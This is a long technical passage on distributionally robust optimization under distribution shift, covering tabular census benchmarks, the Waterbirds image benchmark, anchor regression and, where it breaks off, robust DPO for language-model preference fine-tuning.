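*On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary and robust methods on shifts of this kind. The August 2025 revision covers 8 tabular datasets, 172 source–target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, where a configuration is a method with one choice of settings. The robust methods did no better on the target data than the ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen affected the results more than the radius or the ambiguity set, which is the set of distributions the adversary can choose from. Conditional shifts were the most common, whereas most research on robust learning deals with covariate shifts.

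These findings are about DRO methods as a group, and a Wasserstein ball is only one kind of ambiguity set. The 2023 version of the study tested five DRO methods, none of which used a Wasserstein ball. In those methods, the adversary can give more weight to some training examples or groups of examples, but it cannot change the examples themselves.

All five methods trained a neural network, while the competing methods for imbalanced data used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and usually does better on tables. Comparing them therefore mixes the effects of the ambiguity set and the model. To separate the two, Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* (slides from 2024), analysed 10,000 DRO models that differed in model type, distance, radius and tuning method. Model type mattered most, and trees performed best. The effect of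 the ambiguity set was inconsistent and depended on the outcome being predicted.

A Wasserstein certificate is hard to get for tree models, because a tree's prediction jumps wherever the tree splits the data, so its loss generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with 14 kinds of distributionally robust optimization, several of them based on the Wasserstein distance. The library solves the robust problem exactly for linear and kernel models, but according to the paper, only heuristic or approximate algorithms exist for tree ensembles and neural networks. A user who requires an exact worst case may lose more accuracy by giving up trees than robust training can recover.

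For each method and each pair in the 2023 version, the researchers tried 200 configurations and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out source data. When they chose by accuracy on held-out target data instead, the DRO methods did much better on one pair, California to Puerto Rico, but so did the tree ensembles.

Without target data, one can still choose the radius by simulating a shift within the training data. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends holding out one source domain at a time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes common choices of the radius as heuristic or even arbitrary, and proposes arranging the examples of each group along a line and holding out one end at a time. Both procedures find a radius that suits the simulated shift, but the real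 shift may be larger or of a different kind.

### How to divide up a loss of accuracy

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained an income model on data from California and found that its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico (*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, version published in 2023). Using a decomposition from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky's *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), they attributed 89% of that loss, about 9 points, to conditional shift.

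Both kinds of shift usually happen at once, and one can compare the model's errors on the same kind of person in two places only if such people live in both. Cai and her co-authors therefore define a shared distribution $S$ of inputs, which favours inputs that are common in source and target alike. If $p(x)$ and $t(x)$ are the source and target densities of the inputs, the density of $S$ is proportional to $p(x)t(x)/(p(x)+t(x))$. Let $\ell_P(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ under the source, and $\ell_T(x)$ its average loss there under the target. Then

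$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell_T]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_T]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_T[\ell_T]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_T]\big).$$

The middle bracket measures the conditional shift, because the inputs stay the same and only the losses at each input change. The outer brackets measure the covariate shift. An example with two kinds of worker shows the arithmetic.

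| | Share, source | Share, target | Share, shared | Error, source | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 80% | 40% | 64% | 10% | 15% |
| Other workers | 20% | 60% | 36% | 20% | 35% |

The model's error rate is 12% in the source and 27% in the target. Changing the source mix of workers to the shared mix raises it to 13.6%. Switching from source errors to target errors while keeping the shared mix raises it to 22.2%, and switching to the target mix raises it to 27%. The second step measures conditional shift, which therefore accounts for 8.6 of the 15 points.

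The split depends on the choice of $S$. If we replaced $S$ with the source mix, the conditional part would be 7 points, and with the target mix it would be 11. A figure such as 89% therefore depends partly on convention. But if California and Puerto Rico have similar mixes of people, the shift between them would not be mainly a covariate shift under any reasonable convention.

The densities are unknown in practice, so the method trains a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. It then gives examples from each distribution more weight the more they resemble examples from the other. The resulting decomposition can suggest a remedy. In one case study, a model that predicts employment was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and the decomposition attributed its losses in the general population to inputs absent from its training data. The remedy in that case is to label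 more data from older people. When the training data included older people but had too many young ones, a substantial part of the loss came from the step between the source and the shared mix, and reweighting the existing examples may be enough.

The 2023 paper gives the following figures for the best XGBoost model in seven settings chosen to represent a range of shifts. The last column measures how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy across all configurations of 22 algorithms (1 is perfect).

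| Task and shift | Points lost | Due to conditional shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
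| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift by changing the proportions of two age groups, because covariate shift dominated in so few of the natural shifts. Across 169 source–target pairs, conditional shift caused most of the performance loss in 80% according to the paper's introduction, and in 87% according to a later passage.

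The $R^2$ column shows that tuning by source accuracy works well in the last two settings and badly in most of the others. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports that source and target accuracy were correlated across 15 tasks. The results may differ because the two benchmarks contain different mixtures of shifts. In TableShift, too, robust methods could narrow the gap between source and target accuracy, but they lost accuracy on the source.

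### A variable missing from the data

To find what had changed between California and Puerto Rico, the researchers fitted one model to each place, weighted both towards the shared distribution, and used a small decision tree to describe where the two models disagreed. The models disagreed notably about college-educated people in business and educational roles. Such jobs typically need communication skills, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers suspected that language was involved. The survey records English proficiency, but the income dataset omits it. When the researchers added it, the part of the loss due to conditional shift shrank substantially, and all 22 algorithms did better in Puerto Rico.

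A hypothetical example shows why a ball around the recorded data is a poor substitute for the missing variable. Suppose college-educated managers make up 10% of the population in both California and Puerto Rico, but 60% of them are high earners in California and only 30% in Puerto Rico. Nothing else differs. A model trained in California predicts a high income for all these managers, so it is wrong about 40% of them in California and 70% in Puerto Rico, which raises its overall error rate by 3 points. The best model for Puerto Rico would predict a low income for them and be wrong about only 30%, so its overall error rate there would be 4 points lower than the Californian model's.

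If changing a label counts as an infinite distance, no ball contains this Puerto Rico, because its overall share of high earners differs from California's. Suppose instead that changing a label counts as a distance of 1, and that inputs are too far apart for the adversary to gain by moving them. Relabelling 3% of the population turns California into Puerto Rico, so a radius of 0.03 is enough. But the adversary may relabel any 3%, and against every model it picks people whose income the model predicts correctly. For every model that is right at least 3% of the time, the worst-case error rate is therefore the training error plus 3 points, so robust training selects the same model as ERM. The ball guarantee is exact here, since the error rate does rise by 3 points, but the shortfall of 4 points remains.

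Training with the log-loss adds the penalty on overconfidence, which affects the most confident predictions first. A predicted probability of 60% for managers is among the least confident predictions a model can make, so robust training would first reduce the model's confidence about other people, for whom nothing has changed.

Suppose next that fluency in English explains the difference. In both places, 70% of fluent managers are high earners, compared with 20% of the others, but 80% of managers are fluent in California and only 20% in Puerto Rico. These figures reproduce the 60% and 30% above. A model with fluency as an input, trained in the ordinary way on Californian data alone, can predict a high income for fluent managers and a low one for the rest. It is then wrong about 22% of Puerto Rico's managers instead of 70%. Recording fluency turns the conditional shift into a covariate shift,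 which the model can already handle.

Adding English proficiency helped in Puerto Rico but brought no significant improvement when the researchers applied the Californian model to South Dakota. Small amounts of target data also helped. For five base methods, adding 250 labelled examples from the group that the decision tree had identified was more effective than adding 250 random examples from Puerto Rico. The researchers describe the case study as a heuristic illustration, but it used information that a choice of radius does not provide.

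One could also use such knowledge to restrict the adversary, for example by letting it disturb only the variables likely to change. Namkoong's slides describe tests of this with support vector machines, on shifts between age groups and between Nebraska and Louisiana. The results varied a lot with the choice of variables, so the modeller has to know which ones matter.

### Experiments in which Wasserstein DRO did better

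Several experiments favour Wasserstein DRO. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) compares it with ERM on artificially perturbed data. Its results with quadratic loss include the following.

| Test data | Shift probability | ERM | Wasserstein DRO | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 1.088 | 0.973 | 9.7% |
| Standard | 0.25 | 1.290 | 1.217 | 4.8% |
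| Perturbed | 0.05 | 1.334 | 1.176 | 11.4% |
| Perturbed | 0.25 | 1.555 | 1.377 | 10.7% |

The improvements are consistent and larger than the reported variation between runs. But an improvement of almost 10% already appears on standard test data, where the shift probability is zero, so reduced overfitting probably accounts for much of the gain. Because the comparison is with ERM, it doesn't show whether a well-chosen penalty would have done as well. The perturbations are also artificial changes to individual data points, much like those a Wasserstein adversary makes.

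*Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) comes closer to the income problem by using real census records. It predicts Californians' incomes after changing the proportions of people under and over 25. A Wasserstein method had the best average results over 100 random samples in each scenario, which the paper attributes to restricting the adversary to the overlap of two ambiguity sets. But the shift is simulated, and it closely resembles the one constructed by age in the benchmark above, where conditional shift caused none of the loss. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would predict incomes in Puerto Rico.

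*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) has the closest match between the shift and the Wasserstein ball. It simulates choosing sites for an experiment so that the results carry over to a wider population. Wasserstein DRO had lower bias and squared error than its rivals whenever there was any shift, but one rival did better when there was no shift. The average bias of Wasserstein DRO still rose from 0.40 to 2.61 test-score points as the shift grew from 0 to 3. The paper acknowledges that the method had a structural advantage because it used the true value of the parameter that describes the shift, and calls for tests in which that value is wrong.

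Results are less favourable on the Adult dataset, which consists of older census records. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) divides it into six groups by race and income and introduces a shift in education. ERM's accuracy in its worst group was 0.08. A standard DRO method did no better, with worst-group accuracy near zero at every setting of its robustness parameter. Group DRO, which minimizes the highest loss among known groups, reached 0.56. Knowing the groups was a great advantage because two of the six had only about 500 members each.

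Natural shifts between states remain hard to describe in advance. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) studies a simpler problem, estimating the share of people in a state who earn more than $50,000, and says it is unclear beforehand which model of the shift may fit. Its new estimators were much more accurate than reweighting in several states, but their confidence intervals could still miss the true share too often in California, New York and Tennessee.

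### Foundation models for tables

Since the first version of the benchmark, tabular foundation models have become a strong alternative to tree ensembles. A model such as TabPFN learns from many synthetic datasets and can then predict labels in a new table from its labelled examples, without further training. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) tested how TabPFN version 3 performs when the proportions of groups change but the distribution within each group stays the same.

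In the simulation, two majority groups made up 90% of the training data and two minority groups the other 10%, while all four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN-3 averaged about 66% accuracy across the groups but only about 31% in the worst group. The cause was its attention weights, which determine how much each labelled example counts towards a prediction. Examples from the same group received 97% of the weight for a typical majority case but only 23% for a typical minority case, so the model's predictions for minority cases relied mostly on people from other groups.

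Kim and colleagues adjust these weights by training 8,320 of the network's parameters, or 0.016% of the total. One version clusters the training examples within each label and minimizes the loss of the worst cluster. The other uses a Wasserstein ball of infinite order, in which each input may move by at most a fixed distance, and also lets the adversary mix the predictions that TabPFN makes from different subsets of the data. After adaptation with the first version, the typical minority case gave 56% of its weight to its own group.

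Both versions substantially raised the average worst-group accuracy on five tabular benchmarks and kept average accuracy over groups competitive. The first version has no Wasserstein ball, so such gains don't require one. Its adversary changes the proportions of groups, which is also how the simulated shift arises.

This adversary could in principle produce the shift in the invented Puerto Rico example. Because the method forms clusters separately for each label, the adversary could give low-earning managers more weight and high-earning ones less. It could just as well do the opposite, so the model would learn to hedge its prediction for managers without learning which change to expect.

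### What a null result can show

A robust model's certificate remains valid even when the model does no better than an ordinary one in a benchmark. Suppose a model has a robust loss of 0.60 at a radius of 0.1, and both it and an ordinary model have a loss of 0.45 in a new state. The bound holds, but it does not help anyone choose between the models. Even a loss of 0.80 would not contradict the certificate if the new state lies outside the ball. The bound of Li and colleagues covers this case by including a term for the remaining distance to the target. The 2023 benchmark also scored models by accuracy and related measures, whereas a certificate usually bounds a training loss such as the log-loss.

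A null result counts against the practical claim that robust training, with a radius chosen in the usual way, will improve results after a shift. The 172 pairs are considerable evidence on that question, though they are far from independent. Of the 169 pairs in the 2023 version, 150 came from just three source states, each paired with 50 targets. Running 90,000 configurations makes the comparison between methods more thorough but adds no new shifts.

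How much a better method could have gained also matters. In 2023 the researchers calculated the target shortfall in relative form, as the percentage by which a source-trained model's error on the target exceeded that of the best model for the target. This excess was small in popular benchmarks that train on one demographic group and test on another, so robust and ordinary methods would have scored about the same there even if robust training worked perfectly. The excess was generally larger in the seven settings in the table, so a null result in those settings is more informative.

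Accuracy on a single target is a harsh test for a method that minimizes the worst case, because the method gives up some accuracy to protect against many distributions and is then tested on only one. The lowest accuracy over all states would be a fairer measure, but Namkoong reports that DRO was unreliable by that measure too. The slides give an example from the health-insurance task, where tree models were trained on the worst-case distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball. Their lowest accuracy over 50 target states improved, but their accuracy over the states in general fell a lot. Worst-case training offers this kind of trade-off, and average accuracy alone doesn't show the improvement in the worst state.

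A more direct test of a Wasserstein certificate would measure the distance from the training sample to each real target and compute the robust loss at that radius. If the calculation is right, the measured loss cannot exceed the bound, so the test would show only how loose the bound is. Frogner and colleagues ran a similar test without any change of population, and even then most of their certificates guaranteed no better performance than guessing.

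## Classifying images when the background stops matching the label

In an artificial problem with two features, we can calculate the exact distance between the training and deployment distributions and what a certificate at that radius guarantees. Suppose a classifier must separate waterbirds (label +1) from landbirds (label −1), which are equally common. One feature describes the bird and always equals the label. The other describes the background, with +1 for water and −1 for land, and equals the label in 95% of training images but only 5% of deployment images. A rule that uses only the bird feature is always right in both settings, while the accuracy of a rule that uses only the background falls from 95% to 5%.

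A real feature's relationship to the label can also reverse, though less completely. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an online retailer whose customers were more likely to leave if they had received large discounts by email. After a major promotion, customers with such discounts were less likely to leave. The mix of customers also changed, and the score of a neural network predicting departures fell from 0.73 to 0.68, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

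### A ball wide enough for the shift

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is used here, with the Euclidean distance between inputs and an infinite distance between different labels. The adversary must change the background of 90% of the images, each by a distance of 2, to turn the training distribution into the deployment distribution. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is therefore 0.9·2 = 1.8.

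Both features are always +1 or −1, so every image lies √2, or about 1.414, from the origin. A ball of radius 1.42 therefore contains the distribution in which every image lies at the origin. In that distribution, all images look the same and half of them show waterbirds, so no classifier is right more than half the time. At a radius of 1.8, the certificate covers the real deployment, but it cannot guarantee an error rate below 50% for any classifier, even the bird rule, which makes no errors before or after the shift.

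The bird rule's own certificate fails at a much smaller radius. Every image is at a distance of 1 from the rule's decision boundary, so a radius of 0.5 is enough to move half the images across it, and a radius of 1 is enough to move them all.

The same conflict arises whenever two labels are equally common and the inputs can take intermediate values. The adversary can take the plan that turns one class into the other with the least movement, and stop both classes halfway. This moves the data by half the distance between the classes and makes them indistinguishable. In the bird example that distance is 1.37, slightly less than moving everything to the origin would require. So a guarantee over a ball that contains the target can be better than guessing only if the shift is shorter than half the distance between the classes.

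### Smaller balls favour the background

A smaller ball gives a usable certificate but doesn't contain the deployment distribution, and training with it can move the model in the wrong direction. For logistic regression, robust training with these transport costs minimizes the average loss plus the radius times the length of the weight vector. Solving this for the bird problem gives the following models.

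| Radius | Bird weight | Background weight | Log-loss in training | Log-loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.83 | 1.18 | 0.010 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.092 | 0.405 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.270 | 0.608 |

As the radius grows, the background weight rises from 31% of the bird weight to 80%. This happens because the two features agree in most training images, so splitting the weight between them gives the same margin with a shorter weight vector. For example, a margin of 2 requires a vector of length 2 if the model uses only the bird, but 1.41 if it uses both features equally. At a radius of 0.67 or more, the weights are zero, as in the collapse described earlier.

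These models still classify every image correctly, because the bird weight is always larger than the background weight. But if the bird is harder to see, so that its feature takes the values ±½ instead of ±1, robust training at any radius between about 0.04 and 0.51 produces a model that follows the background whenever the two features disagree. This model misclassifies 5% of the training images and 95% of the images in deployment. Ordinary regularization with the same norm and penalty weight gives the same model.

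Now suppose that only the background can change, so any change to the bird feature counts as an infinite distance. The deployment distribution is still at a distance of 1.8, but no ball contains the distribution with every image at the origin any longer. The bird rule makes no errors under any distribution in these balls, so its certified error rate is zero at every radius. Robust logistic regression then penalizes only the background weight. The bird weight can grow without penalty until the background adds almost nothing to the fit, and the penalty drives the background weight to zero.

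This guarantee comes from knowing that birds will look the same in deployment. Someone who knows this could delete the background feature, train by ERM, and get the same rule with the same guarantee.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a photographic version of this problem that became a standard benchmark (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

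Their method, Group DRO, replaces the ball with a set built from known groups. Here there are four, one for each combination of bird and background. The adversary may mix the groups in any proportions but may not change the images within a group. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group:

$$\sup_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;z)]=\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;z)],$$

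where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and $q_g$ its share. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and uses these weights in its updates to the network.

Sagawa and colleagues describe this set as having a "wider radius but with fewer degrees of freedom" than a ball. In the artificial example, the deployment distribution is one of the mixtures, and the bird rule has zero error in all four groups. The guarantee therefore covers the reversed backgrounds. It also covers changes in the share of waterbirds, which a Wasserstein ball with fixed labels excludes at any radius.

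The groups alone were not enough for a large neural network. The table shows accuracy in the worst group for a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on a large collection of other photographs.

| Settings | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on squared weights | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
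| One pass through the data | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, both methods fit every training image. The training loss is then close to zero in all four groups, so Group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. The network can memorize 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognize new ones. On a second task, telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, both methods had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%.

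A penalty 10,000 times the usual strength prevents this memorization, so the network has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. ERM then does poorly on the small group, which hardly affects the average, while Group DRO still does well on it. The stronger penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, much as it increased the reliance on the background in the artificial example, though the comparison is loose because this penalty covers all the network's weights. Sagawa and colleagues then added an allowance proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, because small groups overfit more. This raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%.

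Most of the improvement came from using the group labels at all. After a wider search over settings, ERM reached 63.7% accuracy in the worst group and Group DRO reached 91.4%. ERM on rebalanced data, which draws training images equally often from each group, reached 88.0%. The worst-case objective made a real difference on a task with pairs of sentences, where Group DRO reached 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 64.8% for rebalancing.

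### What later work found

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves why Group DRO needs the regularization. The proof covers a linear model with more weights than training examples, trained with squared error on linearly independent inputs. Each step of gradient training changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs. From a given starting point, such steps can reach only one weight vector that fits every example exactly. Counting some examples more heavily changes the path to that vector but not the end point, so ERM and Group DRO produce the same model if both reach zero training error. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks and show that a penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to lower training performance significantly. The theorem doesn't cover a Wasserstein adversary,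 which moves the inputs.

Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds shrank as other researchers tuned the simpler methods more carefully. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report worst-group accuracy of 85.5% for ERM, 87.1% for Group DRO, and 89.1% for ERM on a subsample of 224 training images, 56 from each of the four groups. The difference between Group DRO and ERM on the subsample was not statistically significant. Even the ERM result depended on group labels, because the researchers used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose the settings and the stopping time. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over four benchmarks fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

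Networks trained by ERM had learned to recognize the birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested such a network on birds against a plain grey background, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network whose training images contained no mismatched backgrounds still reached 94% on grey backgrounds. The final layer was giving too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only that layer on a small set with groups of equal size, which raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

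Their retraining is logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. By the earlier equivalence, it is also Wasserstein DRO, with a ball centered on the balanced data in the space of the network's features. Moving the ball's center to the balanced data therefore achieved what widening a ball around the original data could not.

An ordinary model can also get a guarantee for every mixture of the groups. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, study classifiers that return a set of possible labels. A threshold determines how many labels enter each set, and it is chosen on separate calibration images so that the sets contain the true label about 90% of the time. With one threshold for all images, the sets from an ordinary (ERM) model contained the true label for 89% of the test images but only 51%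 of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group raised the lowest group's coverage, the share of its images whose sets contain the true label, to about 85% without retraining. Across training methods, the worst group's coverage varied by up to 36 points with a shared threshold and by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

If new images in each group resemble the calibration images, separate thresholds guarantee 90% coverage in every group, on average over calibration samples, and therefore in every mixture of the groups. The lowest of four measured rates still tends to fall below 90% by chance. The guarantee doesn't require robust training, but the user must know or predict the background type of each new image. It also doesn't ensure that the sets are informative, because a set containing both labels counts as correct. Robust training tended to make the worst group's sets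 smaller.

### Other structured sets and the knowledge they need

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) considers an adversary who can only reweight examples, within limits such as a Kullback–Leibler ball. If the loss is the error rate, the adversary gives more weight to the misclassified examples, and the damage depends only on how many there are. The classifier with the lowest training error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error (until the worst case reaches 100%), so robust training yields the same classifier. This result does not apply to Wasserstein balls, where the damage also depends on how far each example lies from the decision boundary. But Hu and colleagues propose the same kind of remedy, in which the user groups the examples and the adversary can change only the proportions of the groups.

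A Wasserstein ball can still be useful inside such a set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* allows any mixture of the groups and also lets each image in a group move by a small distance, measured in the features that feed the network's final layer. The ball's radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group, so it is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. To test this, the researchers changed the smallest group between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in the training images and all seabirds in the test images. In the celebrity photographs, the blond men wore glasses only in the test images.

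| Data | Group DRO, worst group | With balls inside the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, labels corrected | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds, changed smallest group | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Celebrities, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Celebrities, changed smallest group | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The Wasserstein balls helped most when the images within a group changed, a shift that changing the group proportions cannot represent. But with two labels and a linear final layer, this adversary only lowers each margin by the radius times the norm of the layer's weights. A loss that requires larger margins for smaller groups would have the same effect, and the experiments did not include one.

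Sometimes the training data come from several sources, such as different regions or cameras, without background labels. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* estimates how the label depends on the input in each source and lets the adversary mix these relationships. It also places a small Wasserstein ball around a collection of unlabelled target inputs. The method therefore needs unlabelled target data and sources diverse enough that some mixture of them describes the target. Two photo collections in which the background matches the bird 95% and 80% of the time would not be enough for the artificial example, because no mixture of them has a match rate of 5%. Group DRO can reach 5% because it uses background labels to separate the matching images from the others.

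Causal methods can protect against shifts larger than any in the training data, provided the shifts continue in a known direction. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a recorded variable, the anchor, that influences the data from outside, such as the hospital where a patient was treated. With hospitals as the anchor and $\bar r_h$ for the average prediction error at hospital $h$, their method minimizes

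$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r_h)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_h^2\big],$$

where $r$ is the error for one patient. With $\gamma=1$ this is least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

Suppose a model's errors average +1 at one hospital and −1 at another of equal size, with a variance of 4 around each average. The mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. At $\gamma=9$ the objective is 4 + 9 × 1 = 13, which is the mean squared error at a new hospital where the same shift is three times as large, so that errors average +3 or −3. In general, the objective equals the worst mean squared error over shifts up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as strong as those in the training data. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) says that $\gamma$ corresponds exactly to this set of shifts, and *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*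 (2018) compares $\gamma$ to the radius of a Wasserstein ball.

Anchor regression is a form of regularized least squares. Its penalty protects against large shifts because it includes information about their direction, which a norm penalty lacks. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, argue that a ball wide enough to reach a distant target in one direction also covers many distributions that nobody needs to guard against. The anchor method avoids this, but it requires an anchor variable in the training data, linear relationships between the variables, and causal mechanisms that stay the same.

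The protection from anchor regression also depends on which changes the anchor captures. The average background feature is zero in both photo collections above, because each contains as many waterbirds as landbirds. Anchor regression uses only differences in averages, so $\gamma$ would have no effect. Shen and colleagues extend the method to changes in variances, which protects against shifts in more directions. But *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) points out that the guarantees of such methods still depend on the variety in the training data and don't settle how much robustness is possible when the shift is in a direction absent from that data.

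### Can a better transport cost answer the charge?

Defenders of Wasserstein DRO can reply that the Euclidean distance was a poor choice and that the method allows others. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) studies distances that ignore changes in one attribute. In the worst case, that attribute then takes its most harmful value at every data point, and everything else varies within an ordinary ball. If the background is the ignored attribute, the real shift in the bird example has distance zero, so even the smallest ball contains it.

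The transport cost of changing the background can also be set between zero and infinity. Suppose it is a tenth of the cost of changing the bird by the same distance. The real shift then costs 0.18 instead of 1.8, while moving an image across the bird rule's boundary still costs 1. At a radius of 0.18, the ball contains the deployment distribution, and the bird rule's certified error rate is 18%. If changing the background costs a hundredth as much as changing the bird, a radius of 0.018 is enough, and the certified error rate is 1.8%. The analyst therefore needs to know only that backgrounds change much more easily than birds, and the certified error rate falls as the assumed difference grows.

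This reply refutes the claim that Wasserstein balls cannot handle large structured shifts, but it doesn't show an advantage over regularization. For logistic regression, an ordinary penalty that counts the background weight ten times as heavily gives the same model.

Choosing a transport cost is harder for photographs, because no single number in an image represents the background. Measuring distance between a network's learned features doesn't automatically separate the bird from the background, since Kirichenko and colleagues found information about both in those features, so someone has to supply the distinction. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) supplies it by generating versions of the training images with random backgrounds. It first trains the network to represent different versions of an image alike, and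 then applies Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% without the first step. The method assumes that only the background may change, without needing a Wasserstein ball.

The assumption lowers accuracy if the background stays reliable. Suppose the bird feature matches the label only 90% of the time, independently of whether the background does. The bird rule then has an error rate of 10% in training, compared with 5% for the background rule. If the backgrounds keep matching the labels as often as they did in training, ignoring them lowers accuracy by 5 points. If the relationship between background and label reverses, the bird rule still has an error rate of 10%, while the background rule's rises to 95%. The analyst cannot use the training images to decide which transport cost to choose, because the images are the same in both cases.

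## Fine-tuning a language model when preferences change

A transport cost is even harder to choose for text than for photographs, because the number of words changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing just the word "always" with "never" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a translation preserves it despite changing every word. Since 2025, researchers have nevertheless put Wasserstein balls around the data used to train language models on which answers people prefer.

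Developers collect these data by showing people a prompt with two responses and recording which one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write responses with high scores. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, people prefer a response with score $r_1$ to one with score $r_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same probability under a frozen copy from before fine-tuning, the reference. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the margin is

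$$m=\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big],$$

and DPO minimizes the average of the familiar log-loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

### An ordinary penalty in the simplified model

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) propose WDPO, which minimizes the worst expected DPO loss over a Wasserstein ball. Its adversary can move whole comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label. A second method, KLDPO, uses a Kullback–Leibler ball, so its adversary can only reweight the recorded comparisons. The theory of WDPO works with any distance between comparisons and doesn't determine which one to use.

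The proofs cover log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}$ for a known list of features $\psi$. If the reference has the same form, the normalizing constants cancel and

$$m=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top\big[\psi(x,y^+)-\psi(x,y^-)\big].$$

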